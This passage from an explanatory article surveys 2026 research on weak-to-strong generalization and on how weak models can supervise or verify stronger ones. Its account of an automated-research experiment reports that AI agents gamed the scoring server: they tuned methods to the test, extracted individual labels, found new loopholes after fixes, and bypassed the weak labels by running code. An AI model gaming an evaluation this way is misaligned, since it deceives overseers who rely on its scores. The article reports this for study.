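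where *A* is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error because it can't express it. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The formula gives these values if *A* is 2 and the student inherits either 1 or 4 of the 5 units. In the first case the student beats its supervisors, and in the second it does worse than they do.

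Unlabelled data can't always show whether a supervisor will help or harm the student. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels, but the same supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other. Any method that sees only unlabelled data must therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. RAVEN's choices of supervisor were good in practice, but no such method can guarantee good choices.

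A few correct labels can settle the question. With three supervisors, the labels have to determine at most two unknown quantities, however many features the student uses. The theory doesn't cover training all of a language model's parameters, where the student's features change as it learns. It is still easy to follow the theory's practical advice, which is to train a trial student on each supervisor's labels and compare the students on a few questions with known answers.

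### Nearly closing the gap

The highest PGR reported in 2026 came from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters to train a 4-billion-parameter base model to predict which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested ideas for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

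Several of their best methods used the strong model to assess its supervisor's labels. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's activations for a direction that gave consistent answers when the two responses were swapped. It then treated a weak label as more reliable if it agreed with the answer from this direction. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, discarded the half of the training examples whose labels least matched how the strong model grouped them.

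The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which a server computed from the correct labels. They could therefore tune their methods to the test. Some also worked out individual labels by changing one prediction at a time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

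The methods' results on new tasks are a fairer measure. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which could be noise.

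The search also relied on correct labels to compute the PGR. In the situation it was meant to model, people can't judge a superhuman system's work, so they wouldn't have those labels. They would have to find a method on problems they can grade and hope that it carries over.

### Letting the strong model decide when it needs help

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) also have the strong model assess the supervision, but more directly. They train it to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

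For example, a 14-billion-parameter model gave itself a 99.6% chance of being right about whether "cancer" is the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. It gave itself a 13.4% chance of being right about whether "acid snow" forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain.

These are the results for Qwen-14B as the student, with two different supervisors:

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor alone | Student, all weak labels | Student, selective | PGR, all weak labels | PGR, selective |
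|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading questions | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-1.8B, science questions | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, yes-or-no reading questions | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The selective method was better in every case, but most of the gap on the reading questions remained. The method also needs correct labels from other tasks to teach the model to recognize when it is likely to be right. If the model is confidently wrong about a question, the method trains it on its own mistake instead of using the supervisor's answer, which might have corrected it.

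### Smaller teachers that may be more accurate

Weak-to-strong training also has a commercial use. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer of a leading model has no larger teacher to distill from. A small model is cheap to train with reinforcement learning, so the developer could train one first and transfer what it learned to a large model.

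Ordinary distillation is a poor way to do this because it rewards the student for matching the teacher, including the teacher's limitations. Yu and colleagues use the difference between two small models instead. They build an artificial teacher whose score for each possible next token is

log *S*₀(token) + α × [log *P*(token) − log *N*(token)],

where *S*₀ is the student before training, *P* is the better small model, *N* is the worse one and α sets the strength of the correction.

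For example, the list of primes should continue from 29 to 31. With made-up numbers, the student might continue it correctly with a probability of 20%, the better small model with 10% and the worse one with 1%. Both small models are less likely to be right than the student, but the better one's odds (1 to 9) are 11 times the worse one's (1 to 99). With α = 1, the artificial teacher's odds are the student's odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by 11, which gives a probability of 73%. The student then trains on text it wrote itself to move closer to that teacher.

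*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* combines a small teacher with reinforcement learning. A program scores the student's answers, and these scores determine an update to the student, *g*. The method also records the direction *d* in which the teacher's token preferences moved during its own reinforcement learning. It then enlarges the part of the student's update that lies along this direction:

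new update = *g* + λ × (*g* · *d*) × *d*.

With λ = 0.5, an update of 4 units along the teacher's direction and 3 units across it becomes 6 and 3. If the scores move the student in the opposite direction, −4 becomes −6, so the student can also move away from its teacher faster. When all the student's attempts at a question receive the same score, *g* is zero and the teacher has no effect.

The table shows average accuracy on mathematics for 8-billion-parameter students. The first row uses different benchmarks from the others, and its final figure is an average over five points during training.

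| Method and small models | Better small model alone | Student before | Student after | Correct answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation, 4B model after reinforcement learning | 38.7% | 26.0% | 51.9% | To score the student and to train the teacher |
| Difference between a 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 17.0% | 51.8% | To train the teacher |
| Difference between a 4B and a 0.6B model | 14.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% | None |
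| Difference between a 4B model with correct and with wrong hints | 14.9% | 17.0% | 18.4% | To write the hints |

In the first two rows, the "weak" teacher was smaller than the student but considerably more accurate when training began, so if strength is measured by accuracy, a stronger model was teaching a weaker one. The results are still useful to a developer because reverse distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning alone (39.4%), and taking the difference between two models beat ordinary distillation from the same teacher (46.5%).

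Only the last two rows used supervisors less accurate than the student. The third row's result is the more striking of the two because nobody supplied a correct answer. On code, the same pair of small models raised accuracy by only 1.2 points.

### Weak models as critics

Labelling an answer as right or wrong may be too difficult for a weak supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead have the weak model comment on the strong model's answer, perhaps by noting that a condition is missing, and the strong model then revises it. The weak model doesn't have to find the solution or decide whether the answer is correct.

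On a test of following explicit instructions, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, met all the requirements in 61.6% of prompts. This rose to 72.1% after comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model from the same family. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 competition problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems, with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 40.0% alone.

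The baseline was the strong model's first answer, so some of the gain could come from having a second try. OpenAI's Codex, for example, solved many more programming tasks after reviewing its own drafts. Having the strong model revise without comments would have shown how much the weak critic added.

Bad comments also did harm. The researchers gave the strong model 16 attempts at each science question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved 83.8% of questions without comments, 92.4% with a reused comment that had already fixed a wrong answer, and 83.3% with one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

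For training, Jin and colleagues therefore keep only useful comments. The same strong model then serves as the teacher when it sees the comment and as the student when it doesn't. But they keep a comment only if the revised answer is correct, and checking that requires an answer key or some other reliable test. A supervisor who can't judge the revised answer couldn't filter comments this way.

### Pooling many weak verifiers

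One weak verifier may be unreliable, but many together can do better. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested this with a system called Weaver. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 judges and reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters assessed them. These are average accuracies over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, from the August 2026 version of the paper:

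| How the system picks an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Takes the first answer | 68.4% |
| Takes the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Uses one highly ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Averages ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025, scored 86.7% with a single answer.

A plain average does badly because good and bad verifiers count equally. Weaver estimates how reliable each one is from how often they agree. If two verifiers' mistakes are independent of each other, then

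share of answers both accept = *c* × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − *c*) × FPR₁ × FPR₂,

where *c* is the share of answers that are correct and FPR is the false positive rate. The left side requires no answer key, and a small sample of 1% of the questions is enough to estimate *c*. With many pairs of verifiers, a program can find the rates that fit all these equations best, and Weaver then weights the verdicts accordingly.

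Pooling verifiers helps because of the same independence. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and each verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 68% of wrong ones. One acceptance raises the chance to 65%, and three independent acceptances raise it to 94%. If the three verifiers always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 65%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that gains diminished as they added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

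"Weak" in this study means imperfect. Several of the verifiers were about as large as the generator, so the result doesn't show that a group of much weaker models can check a strong one. Running more than 30 verifiers on each of 100 answers also takes a lot of computation, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept nearly all of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

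### Does success in one direction carry over to the other?

When a strong model catches most of a weak model's errors, it succeeds partly because those errors are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to catch fewer of a more capable generator's errors, so a developer who tests a verifier only on a weak generator can greatly overestimate how well it will handle a better one. Experiments in which the verifier is stronger therefore can't establish that AI can check AI in general, or how a verifier performs once the generator is more capable than the verifier.

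A high PGR also doesn't show that a weak model can verify a strong model's answers, because the strong model is trained on thousands of labels. If 25% of the weak model's labels are wrong at random, the strong model can still learn the right rule because the errors cancel out. When the same weak model judges a single answer, there are no other labels to offset a mistake, so its verdict is wrong 25% of the time.

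Pooling the judgments of several verifiers avoids depending on one model, and Weaver shows how much this can help when the verifiers make different mistakes. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to agree more on their errors, even when they come from different developers. Pooling may therefore help least with the errors that strong models share.

Tools offer a better way around the problem because their reliability doesn't depend on how persuasive an answer is. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge instead of learning from the weak labels. The researchers treated this as cheating because it avoided the problem under study, but it is an obvious choice for someone who only wants to know whether a program works. Tests can still pass a wrong program if they omit the cases where it fails.

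Formal proof goes furthest toward letting weak supervisors check strong models. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it rejects a strong model's invalid proof as surely as a weak model's. A person can rely on the result without being able to find the proof or even follow it. People still have the difficult job of making sure that the formal theorem matches what they meant. A proof that a program sorts every list correctly doesn't help if the user needed the program to do something else. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process every mathematical proof. Judgements about whether an essay is fair or a plan is wise have no formal version to check.

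These methods make strong models closer to weak ones in how hard they are to check, mainly in mathematics, software and other work where success is precisely defined. In other work, a strong model's errors remain harder to find than a weak model's.

### Trusting a verifier that nobody can check

If people can't judge an answer themselves, they might ask the strongest available model to verify it. They then have the same problem judging its verdict.

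People can test the verifier on questions with known answers. If it rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, its false positive rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%. But people need the verifier for questions they can't answer, which are likely to be harder and less familiar. The failures on distorted photographs show that a model that is reliable on familiar data can be much less reliable on unfamiliar data. If experts can settle the hard cases at all, an organisation could reduce this uncertainty by having them settle a random sample, even if each case takes weeks.

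A second approach is to require the verifier to give evidence for its verdict. This works much better for rejections than for acceptances. When a verifier rejects a program, it can supply an input that makes the program fail, and anyone can run the program on that input to check. When it rejects a proof, it can point to the faulty step, and Nie and colleagues found that judging a suspected error is much easier for a model than finding one. An acceptance is correct only if there are no errors anywhere, and apart from a formal proof there is usually no short piece of evidence for that. People can therefore make good use of a strong verifier they don't fully trust by acting on the errors it demonstrates and treating its approval as weaker evidence.

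The verifier could also mislead people in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. None of the researchers behind the automated experiment had predicted how their agents would game the scoring, and when they fixed the known loopholes, the agents found new ones. The researchers noticed the tricks afterwards because they could still understand the agents' methods. Anthropic warns that future methods may be much harder to follow, and argues that people should inspect how automated researchers work as well as their scores.

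A third approach builds trust in stages. People supervise a model only slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps supervise a somewhat better one, and so on. Each model checks the ones below it and acts as the weak supervisor of the next. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with models of increasing size. On chess puzzles, the final student recovered more of the gap than it did when the smallest model supervised it directly. The gains were small on the language tasks, and there were none on predicting human preferences. The chain also has no step where someone outside it corrects an error that each model has learned from the one before.
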